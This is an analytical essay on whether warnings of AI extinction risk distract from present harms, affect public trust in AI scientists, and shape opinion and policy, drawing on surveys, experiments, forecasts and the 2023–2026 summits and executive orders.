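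Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and Swoboda and colleagues think it probably caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. If so, the two could have risen together without either affecting the other. This is the simpler explanation, though it does not rule out Marcus's view that frightening talk attracts some extra money. Even if he is right, the money might not draw attention away from present harms, since companies could spend some of it on fixing them.

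The team also doubts that executives owe their influence to talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence over policy while usually playing down the dangers of their products. The team found little sign that companies were steering discussion towards the future, and gives the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 publicly called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". That part of its case has looked weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026.

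Their evidence about politicians is also out of date. They point out that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. A year later, California enacted a law on frontier AI safety. Politicians now legislate about future dangers, but there is no sign in the state records that they have stopped legislating about present ones.

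Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction may draw some attention away from present harms. Removing bias and toxic language from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so people who worry about different risks will sometimes want different work done.

### Money and careers

Trade-offs like this should be easiest to see in budgets, but Grunewald found no sign that work on present harms was losing funding in 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations take months to arrange grants, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings had much effect.

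*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes a leading argument for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million. That is far more than the Ford grants, but it took money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded such work.

Grunewald did not examine careers, which are harder to trace. A student who spends five years on controlling advanced AI can't spend the same years auditing hiring software, so concern about extinction seems likely to divert some talent from present harms. But many of those students might otherwise have joined an AI company and worked on neither.

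### Who sets the agenda

The distraction claim is most convincing where places are limited, as they are for witnesses at a hearing. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. All three witnesses at the hearing on principles for regulation, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had signed at least one of the letters of spring 2023. None of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings came from a civil society group. One of those seats could have gone to someone who investigates wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Later hearings, however, covered journalism and election deepfakes.

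In Leach's account, however, promises of enormous benefits, the belief that nobody can stop AI, and the wish to keep America ahead drew more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction did. Altman spoke of one day helping to cure cancer, and senators repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications. When the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause, he said "I don't think it's going to happen". If the warnings had dominated these hearings, he would probably have taken a pause, their best-known remedy, more seriously.

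Companies can also crowd out other people without mentioning extinction. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Its report, like the other 17, did not discuss AI with goals of its own. In Scientific American in 2023, Bender and Alex Hanna complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics funded by industry. If policymakers rely on that research, companies will influence the agenda even when they don't take part in hearings.

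The critics have a stronger case about international bodies. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that some of the most influential international initiatives focus on. The British summit's roundtables are a fair example. The summit's organisers said existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation, which is reasonable only if governments give those processes comparable attention.

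The definition of AI safety can also narrow the agenda. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as dealing only or mainly with catastrophes, and argues against drawing a sharp line between those and other harms. If a government sets up an "AI safety" body on the narrow definition, researchers who study discrimination may not qualify for its committees or grants, even though nobody decided that discrimination matters less. Defining the field more broadly and inviting more people to take part would fix much of this, and researchers who warn about extinction could ask for both.

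## Do warnings raise or lower trust in AI researchers?

Americans already trusted AI scientists less than other scientists in early 2024, long before Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings. It is harder to tell whether earlier warnings helped cause this, because the best survey on the subject included AI scientists only after the 2023 letters.

### How much people trust AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults. Panel members rated climate scientists in November 2023, then rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 participants) and February 2025 (1,716 participants).

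The 13 questions covered five factors. Credibility meant being competent and trustworthy and sharing the respondent's values. Prudence meant not feeling superior, not cutting corners and not replacing old problems with new ones. The other factors were freedom from bias, self-correction (catching mistakes and admitting them) and benefit to the respondent and the country. The table gives some of the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is always better.

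| | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
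| Peer review catches their mistakes | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Overall, AI scientists scored significantly lower than both other groups. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the belief that AI research has unintended consequences, the measure on which AI scientists scored lowest. That can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). They trailed by only 0.26 on competence, so people seem to doubt their care and good faith more than their ability.

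The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists’ credibility slips* (2024) reports that 59% of Americans agreed that scientists are trustworthy, but only 28% said so of AI scientists. It also reports that 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of "people like you", compared with 36% for scientists in general.

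Some of this distrust may be about researchers' employers. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which 63% rated their trust in scientists at least seven out of ten, compared with 34% for scientists in private companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also describes distrust of AI extending to the executives who promote it. If Americans picture an OpenAI employee when a pollster mentions AI scientists, they may trust a university professor more than the table suggests.

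The scores did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although far more people were using AI. There is no comparable figure for 2026. That February, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which runs the panel, asked roughly half of its 1,650 respondents the same questions about vaccine scientists and the rest about scientists in general. Its two polls on AI that year, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered the technology and its regulation but not the scientists.

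Anyone who repeats the questions about AI scientists will have to account for a wider decline in trust in scientists. The share of Americans who call scientists in general trustworthy fell from 67% in February 2023 to 55% in February 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026). If trust in AI scientists has fallen by a similar amount, the warnings may not be the reason.

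### What distrust does to support for funding

Low trust seems to affect support for AI research less than one might expect. Walter and colleagues used the five factors and political ideology to predict support for federal research funding. In 2025 these accounted for 46% of the variation in support for science in general, but 20% for AI. For climate science in 2023, the figure was 61%.

The best predictor of support for AI funding was the belief that the research is beneficial. Seeing AI scientists as prudent or credible also predicted support, but at most about half as strongly. A warning that made AI scientists look careless might therefore cost the field little public money, as long as people still expected to benefit from its work. But these are correlations, and a warning about extinction could also change how beneficial people think the research is.

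Many people worry about AI but still support research on it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 70% expected AI to have harmful unintended consequences, and 46.5% supported federal funding for AI research, so at least 16% held both opinions. Among people with a high regard for science as an institution, 62% supported the funding, compared with 32% of those with a low regard for it. AI researchers may therefore have more to lose from a general collapse of trust in science than from the public's particular doubts about them.

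### Recklessness or candour

None of this shows that warnings caused the distrust. Without ratings from before 2023, nobody can say whether trust in AI scientists fell after the letters or had always been low. People also have other reasons for suspicion. In the 2026 Annenberg polls, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 58% expected it to harm employment.

The flat scores from 2024 to 2025 are a little more informative. Employees published their letter on the right to warn in June 2024, and Hinton and others kept giving interviews, yet trustworthiness scores hardly changed. The continued warnings apparently had little effect on the field's reputation, unless something else cancelled it out.

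There are good reasons to expect that warnings can both raise and lower trust. When Hubinger writes that AI could kill all humans and then keeps working at Anthropic, he confirms what many people already suspect about the consequences of AI research, which is roughly how Newport took it. But his statement could also embarrass his employer and frighten its customers, and people tend to believe statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests.

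The same listener can have both reactions, because honesty and prudence are different qualities. A driver who tells his passengers that the brakes may fail is being honest, but they won't think better of his decision to drive. A warning could raise AI scientists' score for trustworthiness while lowering the one for prudence. That would help researchers who want governments to regulate AI, since people would believe them about the danger, but it would hurt those who want governments to leave safety to the companies.

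If this is right, what the speaker does next should matter. Coxon gave up his job and his unvested shares, so he should look more sincere and less reckless than Hubinger. Bengio is a university professor and has no AI company's product to defend. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning from an employee who stays, an employee who resigns and a professor, and then asking them the 13 questions. The closest existing experiments are about climate scientists, politically outspoken academics and a journal that endorsed a presidential candidate.

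### Experiments on scientists who take a public position

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain account of recent evidence to a call for a specific policy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

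*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written for The Conversation by a member of the team, reports that people found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described the evidence. Arguing for cuts to emissions from coal-fired power stations did not damage his credibility. He lost credibility only in the version where he wanted more nuclear power stations. His advocacy did not noticeably harm the scientific community's reputation.

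This suggests that a general call to take AI risk seriously would do little harm to a researcher's credibility, while a call for a specific and unpopular remedy might do more. But regulating AI is not unpopular. In the summer of 2026, 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, told Annenberg that the government had done too little of it. A researcher's call for binding safety rules is therefore probably closer to Wilson's position on coal than to his position on nuclear power. A call for a total ban could do more harm.

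The experiment was also an easy test, because participants saw only a single post, not the interview itself, and rated every version as more scientific than political. Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

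Party politics is much riskier. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political leanings showed in posts based on real tweets. Compared with neutral scientists, people found strong Republicans 39% less credible, strong Democrats 11% less credible, and moderate partisans 7–9% less credible. They were also less willing to read what the partisan scientists wrote. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

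The two experiments are easy to reconcile if people accept scientists advocating on their own subject but penalize them for taking sides between parties. However, in a further test, Alabrese and colleagues showed people economists who shared research on politically charged topics without declaring any allegiance. Republican respondents found these economists less credible when the research clashed with the respondents' own views. Once a subject is associated with one party, its researchers may lose credibility with part of the public just by reporting their work.

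AI had not become a partisan subject by early 2025. On the five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The September 2026 warnings drew in both Cruz and Sanders, which should help keep AI from becoming partisan. Researchers who attach their warnings to one party's programme would give up the advantage of similar ratings from liberals and conservatives, which climate scientists lost long ago.

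The third experiment tested how a political endorsement affects trust in a scientific journal. Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that Floyd Zhang later had about 2,000 people read about the endorsement and compared them with about 2,000 who did not. Trump supporters who read about it trusted Nature much less and were less likely to request its information on COVID-19. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

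*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed that the endorsement damaged trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence that it reduced trust in scientists generally. If the same applies to AI, an unwelcome statement by Anthropic or Hubinger would mostly reduce trust in whoever made it, with rather little effect on trust in colleagues elsewhere.

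The effects Zhang found were larger among people who had not expected Nature to endorse a candidate. A warning from a professional society such as AAAI could therefore put more trust at risk than another interview with Hinton, whose views are already well known. But the surprise might also increase trust in the society, because people learn more from a warning when it comes from a body known for caution. Zhang's experiment can't settle this, because an endorsement doesn't give voters any new information about the candidate that a journal is especially qualified to assess.

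None of the three experiments tested how people react when researchers warn about a technology they are helping to build, as some AI researchers do. Dr Wilson was warning about power stations that other people had built. If he had worked for a coal company and said that its next plant might kill everyone, the participants might have admired his honesty or asked why he still worked there. The experiments also measured reactions within minutes, but the credibility of a warning about the next ten years may depend mainly on what happens during those years.

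### What a false alarm should cost

Suppose one researcher says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date, a sceptic says there is none, and the date passes safely. The first researcher gave this outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 100%, so the evidence favours the sceptic only slightly. To update their opinion, listeners multiply the odds that the first researcher was right by the likelihood ratio, which is 90% divided by 100%, or 0.9.

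The table applies this to a listener who at first thinks the two are equally likely to be right.

| Warning that did not come true | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warning was sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One at 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Ten independent ones at 10% | 0.35 | 26% |
| One at 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| One at 90% | 0.1 | 9% |

If a researcher warns that a disaster is 90% likely and it doesn't happen, the warning damages their credibility as much as about 22 independent failed warnings at 10%. Researchers who fear for their credibility therefore have little reason to hide a moderate estimate, but good reason not to exaggerate it.

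Failed warnings count separately only if they are independent. Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton have all given figures of 10% or more, but they are talking about much the same event, so if it never happens, that is closer to one failed warning than to three. Repeating a warning about the same period doesn't reduce credibility further, but moving the deadline does. Someone who announced a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years, and announced it again each time the three years ran out, would be down to a ratio of 0.73 after nine safe years.

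Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If a researcher gives a 10% chance of disaster and governments respond by halving the risk, a safe outcome has a ratio of 0.95, and listeners learn even less from it. But a researcher whose fears were groundless can also claim that the warning worked, so listeners need some evidence that the precautions removed a real danger before they accept that claim.

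In practice, few people will do these sums, and many won't remember the number. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" easily becomes "they said AI would kill everyone" in a headline or in memory. A listener who remembers it that way will judge a failed 10% warning as if it had been a 90% one, and the speaker will lose far more credibility than they should. Giving a number helps only if people repeat it along with the warning, but leaving it out is worse because nobody can show afterwards that the warning was moderate.

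### GPT-2 and forecasts with dates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then many journalists had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

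If OpenAI meant that releasing GPT-2 carried a 10% chance of serious harm, the harmless release should have barely reduced its credibility on the subject, but if people took "too dangerous to release" to mean 90%, it should have lost most of that credibility. In its announcement, OpenAI described the delay as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, which is closer to the first reading. But sceptics who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm usually assume the second, and OpenAI had given them no figure to check.

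The nine months before November 2019 are a poor test of OpenAI's warning, because the company was still withholding the full model. The fair test began when anyone could download GPT-2, and it caused no disaster then. But the misuse OpenAI described did become common with later, better models. The company was wrong, or at least far too early, about GPT-2, but broadly right about where the technology was heading. Critics who count the episode as a plain failure are judging only what OpenAI said about GPT-2 itself.

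The GPT-2 warning is also weak evidence about extinction risk. OpenAI was worried about spam and fake news, and it was wrong about how soon they would become a problem. Whether people will keep control of far more capable systems is a largely separate question. The episode is better evidence of the company's habit of announcing dangers along with products, which listeners can reasonably remember.

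Forecasts with dates are easier to score. Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 sounded close to certain. Treated as a 90% forecast, it has a ratio of 0.1, so readers should trust his confident predictions much less. The failed forecast is no reason to trust Bengio less, because he didn't make it and doesn't rely on it.

If Naam's comparison is right, *AI 2027* has already proved badly wrong about the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and its authors should lose credibility on the pace of progress. Coxon's warning that AI *could* kill everyone before about 2030 will be harder to judge, because a safe 2030 is compatible with almost any probability below 100%. Hubinger's warning is easier to test because he named a figure and a period. If he meant a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, he gave ten safe years a probability of 80% to 90%. He should therefore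 lose little credibility if those years pass safely, though newspapers might still say in 2036 that he was wrong.

### When dismissals fail

The same test can be much harsher on people who dismiss a danger, because they tend to express more certainty. Suppose a sceptic gives an event a 1% chance and somebody else gives it 10%. If the event happens, the sceptic's ratio is 0.1, the same as for a failed 90% warning. Someone who says an event is impossible has a ratio of zero if it happens, and earlier successes cannot make up for that.

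LeCun gave an unusually clear example in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models could not learn from text that when you push a table, an object standing on it moves too. He didn't think any text explained something so obvious, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's chat models were answering such questions correctly. If "never" meant a 1% chance and an opponent had said 50%, LeCun's estimate was one-fiftieth of the opponent's. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now think there is only about a 2% chance that LeCun's estimate was the better one.

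LeCun could fairly reply that he was talking about understanding the physical world, and that a correct sentence about a table doesn't prove understanding. But his confidence about existential risk rests partly on his view that language models mostly reproduce what people already know, at least outside mathematics and software, and the table example should make his listeners want more evidence for that view. His separate argument that developers can keep AI under control has to be judged by incidents like AISI's.

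Other famous dismissals look less plausible now but have not been proved wrong. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars implied that evil AI was a very long way off, and no such AI has arrived. Many people inside AI companies think automated research is closer than Brookings suggested in 2025, which is evidence against Brookings but not proof that it was wrong. Critics who count these dismissals as failures are judging forecasts before deciding exactly what they claimed, as sceptics do with GPT-2.

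Either side can also look foolish when judged only by its worst forecasts. A fair comparison would need every forecast each person made, with its probability and date, including the unremarkable ones that came true. Most people in this dispute have never given enough forecasts in that form. Until they do, LeCun's forecast about the table and Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology are good reasons to discount each man's most confident statements, but they can't show which camp has better judgment.

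Concern for their reputation gives researchers an incentive to dismiss warnings of human extinction from AI, whatever the true risk. If humanity survives, those who dismissed the danger will look right, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to blame them.

That protection does not extend to smaller disasters, because most people would survive to assign blame. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If that happened, the evidence would favour the experts over a researcher who had put the chance at 5% by a factor of about 12. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the researcher by a factor of 2.5. Someone who wants to dismiss extinction without taking that risk has to say clearly that AI may still cause disasters, as Marcus does.

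## Do warnings change what the public and governments do?

People can believe a warning without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken three months before Coxon resigned. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely cared more about at least two other issues.

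Warnings could influence policy by making voters care enough to press their representatives, or by persuading officials directly. There is much better evidence that they have persuaded officials.

### Which messages people say would move them

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, compared messages about extinction with messages on other themes. Its study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,063 American adults to judge 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least persuasive, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

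Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice ranks themes, so one has to come last. Someone who would happily sign a petition about extinction, but would prefer to sign one about jobs, lowers the extinction score. The test can therefore show only that people think other messages would move them more, not that warnings of extinction fail to move them. People may also be wrong about what would move them. In the team's focus groups, people worried a lot about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, because they thought it was up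 to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A weak extinction message could have lowered the extinction average in the same way.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and the test supports the strategy they recommend. They want to build a movement around jobs, children and relationships, then use it to push for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. Seismic had argued for concentrating on everyday concerns before it ran the test. However, the team takes existential risk seriously, so it had no obvious reason to want to find that the subject puts people off. The team admits that its plan could get no further than age limits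 for chatbots.

They explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but concede that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, challenges this explanation because it did influence public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, a serious AI accident might make warnings of extinction more persuasive.

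### What an hour of argument did

People who hear the whole argument may react differently from people who read one line. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

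The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
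| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from two people, so it is weak evidence. The general pattern could mean that newcomers were learning something, or that they were easier to sway because they did not know the counterarguments.

These attendees were not typical of the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their typical estimate beforehand was already about 50%, ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey. The study had no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him straight after his talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the results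 from people who answered both surveys exaggerate the effect.

The event also had little room to change priorities, because even before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters had agreed with the same wording.

The findings of the Harvard survey and the Seismic test are compatible. An hour of argument can raise the probability that interested people assign to a catastrophe, even if the prospect of that catastrophe does little to motivate most people to write to their representative. Neither study followed participants long enough to see what they did afterwards.

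### Whether September 2026 changed public opinion

Coxon's and Hubinger's posts were a far larger test of how the public responds to warnings, and pollsters soon asked about them. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how concerned people were about human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers another poll from that month, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes one from October in which people rated several risks. The results depend heavily on the wording, as a comparison with The Argument's poll shows.

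| Opinion about AI and human survival | Poll | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Fear that AI could end humanity | Common Dreams, September 2026 | 63% |
| See a high risk of extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | 33% |
| Think extinction likely (registered voters) | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |

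Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably be counted in the first two rows but not the last two. Campaigners who quote the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe are misreading it.

Answers to questions asked both before and after the September warnings changed little. Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, and 53% in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), using a different pollster, put it at 64% in October. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May. The warnings reached an enormous audience, but most of those people already disliked where AI was going.

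Worry about extinction in particular has changed more, and it now divides liberals from conservatives. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found 43% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A survey with the same wording a year later put the figure at 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern fell that year while Hinton and others kept up their warnings. YouGov (2025) then found it rising again after March 2025, well before Coxon's post. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

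The warnings alone probably don't explain the rise, since conservatives read the same headlines and their views did not shift. People also seem to be taking cues from politicians. ABC News found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which has probably influenced his supporters. Public opinion of AI scientists did not split along party lines in early 2025, but their best-known warning is becoming a partisan issue.

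Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The open letters of spring 2023 may have contributed to the rise, but so may the arrival of ChatGPT, and a yearly poll can't separate their effects.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative than positive opinions. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. This is a reason for extra caution about Seismic's test, which used commercial online panels, and about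 small movements in YouGov's figures.

The public needs little persuading to support AI regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year before. In September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

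But their reasons often differ from Hubinger's. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the ABC News poll, extinction ranked below hacking (73%), job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and inequality (54%). A politician who wants votes for an AI safety bill would do better to talk about hacking than extinction.

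### 2023: the statements and Bletchley

There is a good case that a warning influenced a government if officials cite it, the policy addresses the danger it described, and nothing else explains the timing. Britain in 2023 meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk on 30 May 2023. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, he quoted the statement and announced the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). At the summit in Bletchley Park the following week, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm.

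Sunak had other reasons to act. His government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before the statement appeared, and he wanted Britain to become a centre for the industry. He had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and that meeting may have influenced him more than their signing the statement a few days later. Still, the summit's focus on losing control of AI is hard to explain without researchers' warnings, since Sunak could have held an event to promote the industry instead.

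The American case is less clear. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which fits the warnings. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, credits people who hold such views with helping to shape Biden's policy. But the order also covered many harms unrelated to extinction, and Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had also given the president plenty to worry about.

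Public pressure had little to do with it. A few scientists and executives persuaded a few officials, and voters mostly did not notice. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the statement came out and hardly changed during the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Google searches are a crude measure of interest, as the team admits, but they are consistent with the polls.

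### The turn at Paris

New officials could withdraw what a few of their predecessors had granted. Trump repealed many of Biden's rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). Three weeks later, at the Paris summit that followed the one at Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

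The warnings had not weakened. Hinton repeated his when he won a Nobel Prize in October 2024. In January 2025 Bengio and about a hundred other experts published an international report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, in time for delegates to have it at the Paris summit. But the election of Trump, the wish for investment and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap model had startled American investors in January, pushed governments away from safety that winter. This suggests that warnings were not the main influence on policy.

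White House officials later used failed forecasts to dismiss warnings about AI. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people after Altman's boasts about it. According to Obsolete, the venture capitalist David Sacks, by then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". This did not settle the matter with the White House, since Krishnan was answering people who had said AGI was near.

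But Trump had repealed Biden's rules seven months before GPT-5 came out. The disappointment with GPT-5 gave his advisers a better argument for a policy they already had. Researchers who gave early dates made that argument easier to make, but the policy would probably have been the same if they had been more cautious.

### 2026: an order, a ban and three state laws

The federal government began to reconsider in spring 2026, before most of that year's warnings. Trump planned an executive order on advanced AI for May but scrapped it on 21 May. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and Sacks had objected to a 90-day government review of new models as too burdensome. The order he signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, according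 to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It opens by praising the administration's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce among the subjects of the legislative framework Trump had proposed in March, but not loss of control. Officials seem to have acted because new models could help hackers. Researchers had warned about that too, but it is not a warning about extinction. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled.

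The September warnings had a quicker and more visible effect on Congress. Within days, Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, and wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. These officials cited the same danger as the researchers, and the timing leaves little doubt that the warnings prompted them to act. However, Americans were already angry about jobs, power bills and data centres, which made it easy for politicians to join in.

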